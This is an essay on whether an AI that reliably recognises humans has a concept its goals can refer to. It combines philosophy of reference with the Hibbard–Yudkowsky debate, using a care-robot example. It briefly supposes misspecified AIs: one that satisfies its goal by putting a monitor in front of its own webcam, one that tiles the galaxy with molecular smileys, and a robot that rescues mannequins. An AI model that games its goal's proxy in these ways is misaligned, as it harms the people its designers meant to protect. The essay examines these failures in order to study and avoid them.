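# Does an AI That Reliably Recognises Humans Have the Concept Its Goals Need?

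## Recognising a thing, referring to it, and having a goal about it

Value specification is the part of AI design that deals with what a system's goals should be about and how to state or teach them. If the goal is to protect humans, something inside the system has to stand for humans. Designers usually try to achieve this through training. People label a large set of images "human" or "not human", and a learning procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. This produces a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. If the classifier sorts well, does it have an internal state that means *human*? And would a goal built on that state be a goal about humans? Philosophers of language spent much of the twentieth century on the closely related question of what makes a word stand for one thing and not another.

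### The care robot

Suppose a company builds a robot for care homes and gives it the goal of keeping humans safe. The company tests the robot's human detector on a million images, and the detector's verdicts agree with the human labels on 999,000 of them. That is 99.9 per cent, with 1,000 errors. It is a good example of reliable classification: agreement with the intended labels at a high rate, over a stated range of cases. Whenever the detector fires, some internal state of the robot switches on. Here are three candidates for what that state is about:

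- **H**: living human beings
- **L**: things that look like human beings
- **T**: things the labellers would tag as human

The designers meant H, being a living human. In ordinary pictures, the things that fit H are also the things that look human and the things that labellers tag as human, but in unusual pictures these can differ. A good waxwork looks human, and a labeller who sees a photograph of it will tag it as human, but it is not alive. A living man buried under rubble with one boot showing doesn't look human in the picture, though an attentive labeller will work out that he is there. If labellers are told to ignore very small figures, they won't tag the people at the far end of a street, even though those people are human and look human.

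Suppose that any two candidates disagree on at most 300 of the million images. (With 150 pictures of each odd sort, every pair would disagree on exactly 300.) Suppose also, for simplicity, that the test labels match T perfectly. The detector then makes 1,000 errors by the standard of T. If H is the standard instead, at most 300 of the right answers change, so the detector makes between 700 and 1,300 errors. The same holds for L. The detector therefore scores 99.90 per cent by T and between 99.87 and 99.93 per cent by H or by L. These all round to 99.9, so nobody can tell from the score which candidate the state is about. A better detector would not help much, because even one that matched every label would score at least 99.97 per cent by H and by L.

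Looking at the individual errors instead of the total is useful, since the designers should know if the detector fires at every waxwork. But they could describe that finding in two ways. The state may be about L, in which case the detector got the waxworks right, or it may be about H, in which case the detector made a mistake, as people do with waxworks. Closeness of fit cannot decide between these descriptions, because the best-fitting candidate is always "whatever makes this detector fire", and by that standard no detector ever makes a mistake.

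People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have met this problem before. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an attempt to teach an AI the concept "strawberry". One user puts objects in front of a webcam, and a second user looks at the scene and labels it. Each label results from a chain of causes that runs from the farm to the strawberry, to the second user seeing it, to a judgement, to the press of a button. The designers want to point at the strawberry, and the button is the finger they point with. Arbital also describes an AI whose goal concerns images that look like gloves, which it could fulfil by setting up a realistic monitor in front of its own webcam. The care robot could go wrong in a similar way. If its goal is about L, then in a fire it has as much reason to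 carry out a shop mannequin as a patient, and more reason to carry out the mannequin than the man under the rubble.

### Three steps that people run together

Getting from "the robot recognises humans" to "the robot has a goal about humans" takes three separate inferences. In an early proposal, Bill Hibbard suggested that machines should learn to recognise human happiness, and that what they learned should then be built in as what they value. His proposal depends on all three inferences.

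**From recognition to a concept.** A concept is an internal representation that a system can use in thought, inference and planning, and not only in sorting. A smoke alarm only sorts air into smoky and clear. A robot with a concept of humans could infer that someone is probably behind a locked door and will soon need air. A system that detects humans might use its detections in reasoning of that kind, or it might only use them to switch on a light.

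**From a concept to the designers' referent.** Even a rich concept may be a concept of the wrong thing. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, explains that the extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. He adds that this is a severe idealisation, since most words have fuzzy edges. His example of two terms that share an extension but differ in meaning is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", assuming that every animal with one organ has the other. For goals it is better to count possible things as well as actual ones, because a planner compares situations that do not exist yet, and might bring about one in which the two terms no longer share an extension. For example, a world where H and L nearly coincide can become one full of mannequins, where they do not.

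An agent can have an accurate concept of something without having a goal about it. A burglar uses his concept of the police to avoid them, but his goal is to get jewellery. Similarly, a robot could represent humans accurately and predict where they will walk, yet have a goal about something else, such as the readings of its own detector.

Philosophers have worked mostly on the step from a concept to its referent. Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing or kind it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) distinguishes two tasks for a theory of reference. Semantics assigns each expression its value, and metasemantics explains what gives the expression that value rather than another. In the care robot's case, "The state is about H" is a semantic claim. The metasemantic question is which facts could make it true: the robot's wiring,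 its training history, its designers' intentions, or something else.

### Reference from outside the head

Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's or system's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates this with mosquito bites. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it. A surgeon's perfect copy is not one, even though examining the skin would not reveal the difference.

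Hilary Putnam argued for externalism with a science-fiction example. Twin Earth is just like Earth, English speakers included, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, neither planet has the chemistry to discover the difference. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart, Twin Oscar, matches him in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. (The example ignores the water in the two men's bodies.) On Putnam's view, Oscar's word "water" already referred to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, although scientists would need about fifty more years to discover what the liquids were made of.

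The explanation begins with how people teach the word. Somebody points at a glass and says "this is water", which means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. This holds only if the glass contains what the community has mostly been calling water, so it fails if the glass turns out to contain gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their nature, which may take any amount of science to discover. So an English speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even though nobody alive then could have detected the mistake.

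The two Oscars have the same ability to recognise things. If Twin Oscar were moved to Earth overnight without knowing it, he would tell H₂O from gin and milk as well as any local does. Yet on Putnam's account his word "water" would still refer to XYZ, at least at first, so he would be wrong every time he called H₂O "water".

In a robot version of the thought experiment, two detectors have identical weights and so give the same image identical scores. One was trained among humans, the other on a planet whose inhabitants look and move like humans but have an entirely different biology. An externalist could hold that the detectors' states are about different creatures. This takes the argument further than Putnam did. Other philosophers extended it from words to thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but Oscar speaks a language and intends to name a kind of liquid, while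 an image classifier does neither.

In Putnam's elm and beech case, by contrast, a speaker refers to something he cannot recognise. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he admitted that his concept of one was exactly his concept of the other. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm he would have been wrong. He referred to elms through deference, the practice of using a word to mean whatever other people, or the experts, mean by it. *Meaning and reference* (Putnam, 1973) calls this a division of linguistic labour. This division has a limit that matters for machines. According to *Putnam*, a Sacramento State teaching handout, he thought a layman could use a word like "elm" without being able to recognise elm trees, but that we could hardly use the word at all unless somebody, such as a botanist, could recognise them.

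Saul Kripke came to similar conclusions by considering proper names. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke asks us to imagine that an unknown man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Schmidt would then fit the description people have in mind when they say "Gödel", but Kripke says they would not be referring to Schmidt.

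He explains names differently. Somebody first gives a thing its name in a "baptism", either by pointing at it or by describing it. Other people pick the name up in conversation and pass it on, and each of them must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man at the far end of such a chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman was "a physicist or something" and cannot distinguish Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist.

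Kripke did not claim that this was a complete theory, and his own examples show why. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is connected to the Emperor by a chain of uses, but is no longer talking about him. Even if we treat the labelled training images as a baptism for the robot's state, Kripke's picture does not settle whether the state refers to the living human, the look of the human, the labeller's judgement or the tag, since all four are links in the chain. His picture also relies on an intention to keep the reference fixed, and it is far from clear that a detector has intentions.

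On these views, recognition is neither sufficient nor necessary for reference. Twin Oscar on Earth recognises H₂O, but his word "water" refers to something else. Putnam can refer to elms even though he cannot recognise them. So the robot's score of 99.9 per cent does not establish that its state is about H, and its 1,000 errors are not evidence against this.

Gareth Evans is a serious opponent of the claim that recognition is unnecessary. *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* (2020) describes Evans as accepting, and Putnam as rejecting, the principle that thinking of a thing requires an ability to discriminate it from others. Evans's position looks stronger for the robot than for Putnam, who can defer to botanists. A detector that talks to nobody has no experts to defer to, so it has to rely largely on its own ability to discriminate.

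Two detectors with identical weights will behave identically in the same room, so an engineer might ask why it matters what they refer to. Some philosophers who resist a purely externalist account start from a similar thought. Jerry Fodor, for example, proposed that Oscar and Twin Oscar share a "narrow" content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a function from a context to what the thought is about in that context. Narrow content may well be better for predicting what a robot will do next, but reference provides a standard by which some of the robot's actions are mistakes. In a system that can learn, the difference in reference also affects behaviour. An English speaker who learned the chemistry would stop calling XYZ "water", while a detector with frozen weights would keep responding as it did before.

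### Reference by description

Putnam and Kripke were attacking an older view, descriptivism, which still has defenders. In Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell's classical version, a speaker associates a description with a name, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits that description. The view has much in its favour. If someone says that Boris likes to party and you ask which Boris, "the former Prime Minister" answers the question. Descriptivism also explains how someone could learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus", even though both names refer to Venus, because the speaker attaches a different description to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that descriptivism explains how sentences about Santa Claus can be meaningful even though he doesn't exist. Kripke himself praised the "marvelous internal coherence" of the ideas he was abandoning, and admitted that it took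 him some time to get free of them.

Descriptivism gives a fairly definite but unwelcome answer for the care robot. In training, the detector acquired a pattern of visual features. If that pattern serves as the description, the state refers to whatever fits the pattern, which is L or something close to it. A descriptivist who wants the state to refer to H has to find a richer description elsewhere in the robot, perhaps in its world model, the part that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Even then, a simple list of properties would not be enough. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, pointed out that a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Similarly, many people in a care home lack some feature that a list of typical human features would include.

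One of Kripke's arguments against the descriptivists bears on T. Suppose a descriptivist falls back on saying that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replied that if everybody used the name that way, nobody would have attributed the proof to anyone in the first place, and the description would be circular. The same holds for "things the labellers would tag as human". The robot's state could be about those things, but the labellers' own word "human" could not. If they meant only "what we would tag as human" by it, they would have no basis for deciding whether to tag an image.

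Modern descriptivists have better replies. Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* mentions several new kinds of description they have devised to answer Kripke's arguments, including causal ones. "Gödel" might mean something like "the person causally responsible for my use of this name", in which case Schmidt does not fit after all. Chalmers's *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* gives a reason to take this reply seriously, though it can look like a trick because it writes the externalist's causal chain into the description. We rely on our own judgement about the story to know that "Gödel" does not refer to Schmidt in it. If causal history could overrule such judgements even when people are well informed and have thought carefully, people might be systematically wrong about whom they are discussing, and there is little evidence for that. If it never overrules them, the simpler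 hypothesis is that the causal condition was part of what speakers had in mind all along.

If Chalmers is right, the robot's causal history will not help it much unless the robot has some grasp of that history, or at least some disposition to treat it as relevant. A bare detector has neither. But Chalmers also grants that some words or concepts must connect with the world by means other than description. If every word got its referent from descriptions made of other words, almost any world with enough objects would satisfy all the descriptions, in countless ways.

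In the 2020 survey of philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 58 per cent of the roughly 1,500 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, and 26 per cent internalism. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer was therefore exaggerating when she told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." Opinion on proper names was almost evenly split, with 39 per cent for the Millian view, that a name means just its bearer, and 36 per cent for the Fregean view. The evidence consists largely of people's judgements about invented stories, and those judgements may vary between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2004 study by Edouard Machery and colleagues in which most of the East Asian participants sided with descriptivism. It would be rash to certify a robot on the strength of either theory alone.

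The main answers to the question about the care robot draw on these theories and on alignment research:

- Accurate recognition is enough: a system that picks out humans over a wide enough range of cases has the concept its goals need, and more training will deal with the errors that remain.
- Labelled examples leave the meaning open, because any finite set of labels fits many different concepts.
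- Training fixes the referent, because a state is about whatever training selected it to track, even on occasions when it misfires.
- A language community fixes it, so that an AI which takes over human words may take over their reference as well, a possibility that Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend for language models.
- The world supplies the categories: some ways of dividing things up are so useful for prediction that any capable learner will arrive at them, and "human being" may be one.
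- The designers can avoid having to get the concept right in advance, by giving the AI a goal that points to whatever they meant and leaving it to find out what that was.

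## The case that accurate recognition is enough

Hibbard offered his proposal as an alternative to rules. He thought Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, were unworkable because any law is ambiguous and somebody has to judge how it applies. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Animals learn how to behave without laws, guided by a few basic values, such as avoiding pain, that encourage some behaviours and discourage others. Hibbard wanted machines to have a value of this kind, and he chose love for all humans.

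Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into more complex machines, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever those machines had been doing. The machines could also learn to predict happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and treat the predictions as values too. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

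In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft chapter that used the proposal as an example of failure. He suggested that if the trained recogniser put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face, a machine with enough power might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that this scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than present-day humans. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, still argues that reducing happiness to a count of smileys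 is hardly a sign of intelligence, while granting that badly specified goals are a real problem. The argument seems plausible for the care robot, since a robot that can plan the evacuation of a burning building will surely notice that mannequins don't breathe.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would notice such things, but objected that it might still not know which side of the difference counts. A computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but to sort them into "human" and "not human" it needs a standard, which neither photograph contains. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) had already warned against imagining that an AI will review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. The AI is the code, he wrote, and a network the size of a galaxy could learn the same unintended category from the same examples.

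Hibbard's best reply came in an email ten days after his first. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and argued that it would. People depend on agreeing about classifications, and they agree well enough to know what they mean by their words. A sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to agree with them if agreement reinforces its classifications. There will be borderline cases, but people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and nobody thinks a molecular smiley is human.

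That "if" matters because reinforcing agreement with people trains a machine towards T, the things labellers would tag as human, and T is a good stand-in for H only where the labellers can tell what they are looking at. The charge of contradiction also overlooks the 2001 design, in which engineers take the recogniser from fairly simple machines and fix it in place inside a more capable one. The capable machine could tell mannequins from humans and still get its rewards from a component that can't. By 2004 Hibbard had abandoned the hard-wiring in favour of recognition that keeps learning from people's agreement, and he told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the earlier paper.

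### Legg's argument from abstraction

Two years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defended a more careful version in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, a post about Hibbard's proposal. Legg thought happy faces were too shallow a goal, but he held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, which are categories that capture regularities in the world and so help an agent with a wide range of goals. He argued that a superintelligent machine might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it failed to distinguish smiling faces from happy people. Given enough varied information, he thought, it would have good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, and engineers could open up its "brain", find those models and connect them to its goals.

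Yudkowsky replied that the issue was classification, not differentiation. A superintelligence will know that the smile of someone with half their face burned off is unusual, but that doesn't settle whether it is a positive or a negative case. He also denied that each thing has a single deepest category. An apple is a red thing, an organism shaped by evolution, and a commodity. A machine could have excellent abstractions for all of these categories, and its designers would still have to get the right one into its goal. A resident of the care home is likewise a human being, a source of heat, and a paying customer.

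Legg admitted that he wasn't sure about the burned face either. He insisted, though, that categories reflect structure in the world, and said that he had formed an abstraction of solid objects before he knew any words for it. Yudkowsky accepted this for categories that help with prediction, but thought that categories based on human values have more complicated boundaries. He gave the example of poisons, which follow no obvious grouping of substances because what counts as a poison depends on how each substance interacts with the human body. Legg answered that he had never seen hemlock but knew it was poisonous from hearing how Socrates died, and that a machine could learn human morality in much the same way, from soap operas and political debates.

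In Yudkowsky's last illustration, a man called Bob believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. To predict what Bob will do, you need to know about his belief, but as long as he cannot see inside, you don't need to know whether the diamond is there. Yudkowsky's point was that a machine that studies people in order to manipulate them needs a model of what they believe is right, but does not need to know what is actually right.

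The illustration counts somewhat against the care robot, since a system that only has to predict labels needs to represent what the labellers think they see. But people can find out who is human. They talk to each other, discover that the figure in the shop window doesn't answer, and correct themselves. Separating H from L is also useful to a robot that works among people, because humans fall over and ask for water and mannequins do not. Legg's optimism is therefore better founded for "human" than for "right".

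Hibbard and Legg seem to be right that an AI can form the category. In a much later comment under the same post, a reader reported that a language model gave the right answer about molecular smileys. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky would have expected this from any model trained to please human raters, so the answer did not show that he was wrong about goals. Legg himself had warned that a machine with a good model of human ethics need not adopt that model as its goal.

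### Dretske's informational theory

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed a theory that might explain why a state that reliably picks out humans should *mean* human. Hibbard and Legg did not have such a theory. Dretske's informational theory ties what a state represents to what it reliably varies with under suitable conditions. It starts from the kind of information that tree rings carry about a tree's age, which exists whether or not anyone can read it. A machine could therefore have this kind of information without speaking a language or intending anything.

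Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it with a conditional probability. Let r be the signal and k whatever the receiver already knows. Then r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading guarantees that there is some. The connection must also be lawful, so a thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at the same temperature.

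Dretske insists on a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9, partly because information would otherwise get lost in transmission. Suppose a camera signal makes it 91 per cent likely that a detector is right, and the detector's firing makes an alarm 91 per cent reliable. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the alarm is right only about 83 per cent of the time, so each link meets a 0.9 threshold but the whole chain does not. The same problem arises with two separate facts that each have a probability of 0.91, because a signal could carry the information that each is true without carrying the information that both are. Dretske also thought that information should be enough for knowledge. If you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

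The care robot fails this standard, and can fail it badly despite its score of 99.9 per cent. Suppose for now that the test labels are correct, that half of the million images show humans, and that the 1,000 errors divide equally between misses and false alarms. The detector then fires 500,000 times, 500 of them wrongly, so the probability that a human is present when it fires is 0.999. In a corridor at night, where only one frame in a thousand has anyone in it, the same error rates would produce 999 correct firings and 999 false ones per million frames, and the probability would drop to one half.

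In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes thought the requirement of certainty was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Most engineers would probably agree that it is a mistake, since hardly any real sensor meets the requirement. But a threshold below certainty brings back Dretske's problems with chains and conjunctions, and it would make the content of the robot's state depend on how busy the corridor is.

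A more serious difficulty is that Dretske's definition rules out false information. The robot's state carries the information that a human is present only if a human is present every time the state occurs. If it occurs even once in front of a mannequin, it never carried that information. So a state that means *human* in this sense can never be wrong. Dretske explained false belief by a role that a state acquires during learning and may later fail to perform. That explanation relies on the detector's history, so on his account present accuracy is not enough.

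Even a perfect detector would carry information about too many things. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the bell's ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. In the same way, a flawless human detector would carry information about humans, the light reaching the camera and the voltages in its sensor, but a goal needs to be about one of these in particular.

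### Human, or mannequin at dusk?

Suppose the care robot's detector is reliable in daylight, but mannequins also trigger it at dusk. The designers would like to say that the resulting state means *human* and that the robot makes mistakes in bad light. They need a reason to prefer this description to one on which the state means *human or mannequin at dusk* and the robot has made no mistake. The second description fits the causal facts better, since it covers everything that triggers the state.

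Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for a statement of the form "A or B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the problem's best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, and illustrates it with someone who mistakes a fox for a dog in poor light.

A defender of Hibbard could answer that only the detector's responses in good conditions determine what its state means. In good light, at a sensible distance and with nothing in the way, the detector responds to humans and not to mannequins, so the state means *human*. This rules out the mannequins, but even in good light the detector responds to a pattern of pixels as well as to a person. It is also unclear why the detector's responses in daylight should fix what the state means in the evening, since it might mean *human* by day and *human or mannequin* by night.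 The designers choose daylight as the standard because the robot gets the right answers then, but this assumes that they already know what a right answer is.

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes can make you think of dogs only because dogs do so and foxes sometimes look like dogs. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too. If you learned to recognise foxes, dogs would go on having it. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state means X if it meets these conditions:

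1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and does not consist in one connection having produced the other in the past.

We can apply this to the care robot by breaking either the link from humans to the state or the link from mannequins at dusk to the state, and checking whether the other remains. The result depends on how we break the link.

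| Change | Do humans still trigger the state? | Do mannequins at dusk still trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the detector on pictures of mannequins at dusk | Yes | No |
| Engineers remove the detector's response to the human outline | No | No |
| During an epidemic, everyone in the home wears a bulky protective suit | No | Yes |

The first two changes produce the result Fodor needs. The link from humans survives when the link from mannequins breaks, but the mannequin link breaks when engineers break the human one. In the epidemic, however, the detector is unchanged, and people lose the appearance it responds to while the mannequins keep it. Fodor could reply that changing the detector is the fairer test, but his three conditions don't require that.

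The epidemic shows that humans trigger the state through their appearance. If the detector stopped responding to that appearance, humans would no longer trigger it, but if humans changed their appearance, the old one would still trigger it. So the link from humans depends on the link from the human look, but not vice versa, and by Fodor's conditions the state means L, the human look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for dogs and the patterns they produce on the retina. Giving the robot extra senses may not solve this. If it could also respond to voices and warmth, no single link would support all the others, but any of them could fail while the rest continued, so there might be no fundamental link left to give the state a meaning.

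An engineer would probably explain the dependence by pointing to the training data. Mannequins trigger the detector because it learned from pictures of humans, and it did not learn about humans from pictures of mannequins. This asymmetry is real but historical, so Fodor's third condition excludes it. He had good reason to exclude it, since a bell can make a dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation does not mean *food*. Saying that mannequins trigger the state because the robot mistakes them for humans would assume that the state means *human*, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

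The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution to the problem commands general agreement. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said that people there accept that nobody ever properly solved it. The post takes the milder view that the theories still made important progress. Hibbard's defenders could adopt that view and still face a difficulty, because the informational theories do worst with a system like the care robot's detector, which has only one way of detecting humans and no means of checking its results.

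### Recognising humans and thinking about them

Even if the detector's state did mean *human*, it might not be a concept. In the late 1990s, Fodor argued that there are no "recognitional" concepts, which would be concepts that a person has partly by being able to recognise good examples in good conditions. Many philosophers had thought that *red* was one.

Fodor began from the fact that concepts combine. Anyone who has the concepts *pet* and *fish*, and can put concepts together, has the concept *pet fish*. So whatever it takes to have the simple concepts should carry over to the compound. The ability to recognise examples does not, because somebody might be very good at recognising typical pets, such as dogs and cats, and typical fish, such as trout, without knowing that a typical pet fish looks like a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Fodor concluded that this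 ability is no part of having a concept.

The pet fish problem also arises for the care robot. If a resident falls asleep with a blanket over her head, a robot with excellent human and blanket detectors will detect only the blanket, because a human under a blanket looks like a heap of bedding. Combining the two outputs does not help. Engineers could train a third detector on covered sleepers, but they would then need others for people behind curtains or in wardrobes. A robot that could combine the concepts *human* and *under the blanket* could suspect that somebody was there without having seen an example of a covered person.

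Fodor concludes more than his argument supports. Critics have answered that the references of concepts are what need to combine. The pet fish are the things that are both pets and fish, however people recognise either. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) argues that Fodor's attacks rest on fallacies, but also that philosophers should abandon the notion he attacked. The critics may well be right about what makes a concept refer, but their reply doesn't explain how a robot with two detectors could think about the person under the blanket.

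In Ruth Millikan's view, having a concept of a kind means being able to re-identify it, so that what you learn about it on one occasion is available on the next. You may recognise it by sight, by sound or through what other people tell you, and no single method is essential. The ability is also fallible, so a man who sometimes mistakes a stranger for his brother still has a concept of his brother.

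This is probably the best philosophical support for Hibbard's side, because the care robot could have the concept despite its 1,000 errors. But it requires more than the test measures. The robot would have to learn from one resident that humans need water and apply this to the next, including one it could only hear. One could still ask what makes this an ability to re-identify humans rather than things that look and sound human. Millikan answers that this depends on what the ability is for, which depends on its history rather than its current success rate.

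Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, bases his account of concepts on the representations that we freely recombine when we deliberate. Fisher's *Distinctively Human* illustrates Shea's view with the concept of lavender. You can use it to infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that "some plants are purple", or to imagine how lavender would look by your front door and whether bees would come. Shea's account is meant to explain how one representation can be used in both ways, by serving as a movable label that also gives access to stored sights, smells and facts.

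Fisher takes this to count against language models, which have no senses to draw on. Shea is less strict, and treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A demanding definition would require everything that goes on in human deliberation. A less demanding one might require only general-purpose combination, and could include young children, some animals and some computers. He adds that meeting only the less demanding definition would not by itself give a system human powers of inference.

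Even the narrower definition requires the care robot to combine *human* with other concepts, and testing it on a million labelled images would not show whether it can. The designers would have to see what the robot does when the lunchtime count is one person short and every room looks empty. If it can combine *human* with *missing* and *behind a closed door*, it will start trying the doors, even though its detector has not detected anyone.

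## The case that labelled examples leave the meaning open

Hibbard expected better training to remove a recogniser's remaining errors. In *Magical Categories*, the 2008 post that drew Legg's comments, Yudkowsky argued that training examples alone cannot do this, because any finite set of them fits many different categories.

He imagines an AI that learns "smile" from eleven labelled pictures, with three smiles as positive examples and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The AI later becomes a superintelligence and meets eleven new things: a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two molecular factories and two molecular smileys. The designers want it to classify only the new smile as a smile. But a category that also includes the molecular smileys fits all the original labels, as does every one of the 2^11 = 2,048 possible ways of sorting the new things.

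Yudkowsky then counts the possibilities for pictures in general. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. In an earlier post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, he had already stressed that the number of possible things is vast and the number of possible concepts is far larger.

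The arithmetic is easier to follow with images two pixels on a side. Four pixels give 16 images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into positive and negative. Each label halves the number of sortings that still fit, so 64 remain after ten labels. For any of the six unlabelled images, 32 of those sortings make it positive and 32 make it negative. A learner that weighted these sortings equally could only guess an image's label until it was given. With the larger images, such a learner would need 2^65,536 labels, but the care robot's designers have a million.

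Real learners generalise from a few examples, so they must favour some categories over others. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit its data. Someone who draws a straight line through a row of dots has a bias towards straight lines. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture and training procedure. Yudkowsky concludes that the learner's bias, not the data alone, picks the category. The right category, however, depends on what the designers want.

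This conclusion is correct, but the enormous number of categories gives it only limited support, because nearly all of them are nonsensical and no sensible learner would adopt them. The practical danger comes from a few rivals that a sensible learner might adopt, such as L, the things that look human.

Yudkowsky had reason to expect trouble from rivals of this kind. He thought that people instantly reject the molecular smiley because they know what they want the AI to do, and that they use this knowledge without noticing. People sorting artworks, who have a different purpose, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Some later cases, such as the dispute over Terri Schiavo's life support, depend on considerations that played no part in labelling the earlier ones.

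### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly sorts another 100 photographs that the researchers had kept back. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

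He warned that the tank story might not be true, and it probably isn't. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992. In some, the network is supposed to tell tanks from forest, and in others Russian tanks from American ones, but it learns to detect the clouds, the time of day, or a difference in how the film was developed. Gwern suspects the story grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, and thinks it exaggerates a real problem. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, comes from researchers who deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

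Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, recalled a case he had seen himself. A friend in Italy had trained an early network to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets. His friend checked and found that the network was using them.

Whatever its origin, the tank story illustrates a real problem with testing. The 100 photographs that the researchers kept back had the same flaw as the 100 they used for training, so testing on them could not reveal it. The care robot's million test images have the same weakness if they come from the same source as its training images. Statistical theory supports inferring future success from past success only when both sets of cases come from the same process. Any distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases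 in training and those in use, removes that support.

### Primates, bodies and clothed things

Philosophers found a similar difficulty in the causal theory of reference. Somebody can name a kind by pointing at an animal, but that animal belongs to many kinds at once. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny give the example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. The qua problem is to explain what makes the new word apply to one of these kinds and not another. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the speaker might have named the animal as an echidna or as a mammal. The problem also arises for individuals. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, discusses a cat called Nana. The person who names her may see only her head for a moment as she comes round a corner, yet "Nana" refers to the whole cat throughout her life.

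Every picture of a human is also a picture of a primate, of a body and, usually, of something in clothes. Labelled training has an advantage over pointing because it includes negative examples. A gorilla labelled "not human" rules out "primate", and a scarecrow with the same label rules out "clothed thing". "Clothed primate" still fits until the set includes an unclothed human, such as a baby in the bath. A varied set of pictures can eliminate many rival categories, but not one that differs from the intended category only in ways a picture does not show. If a photograph of a waxwork matches a photograph of a person pixel for pixel, no detector that receives only the photographs can distinguish them.

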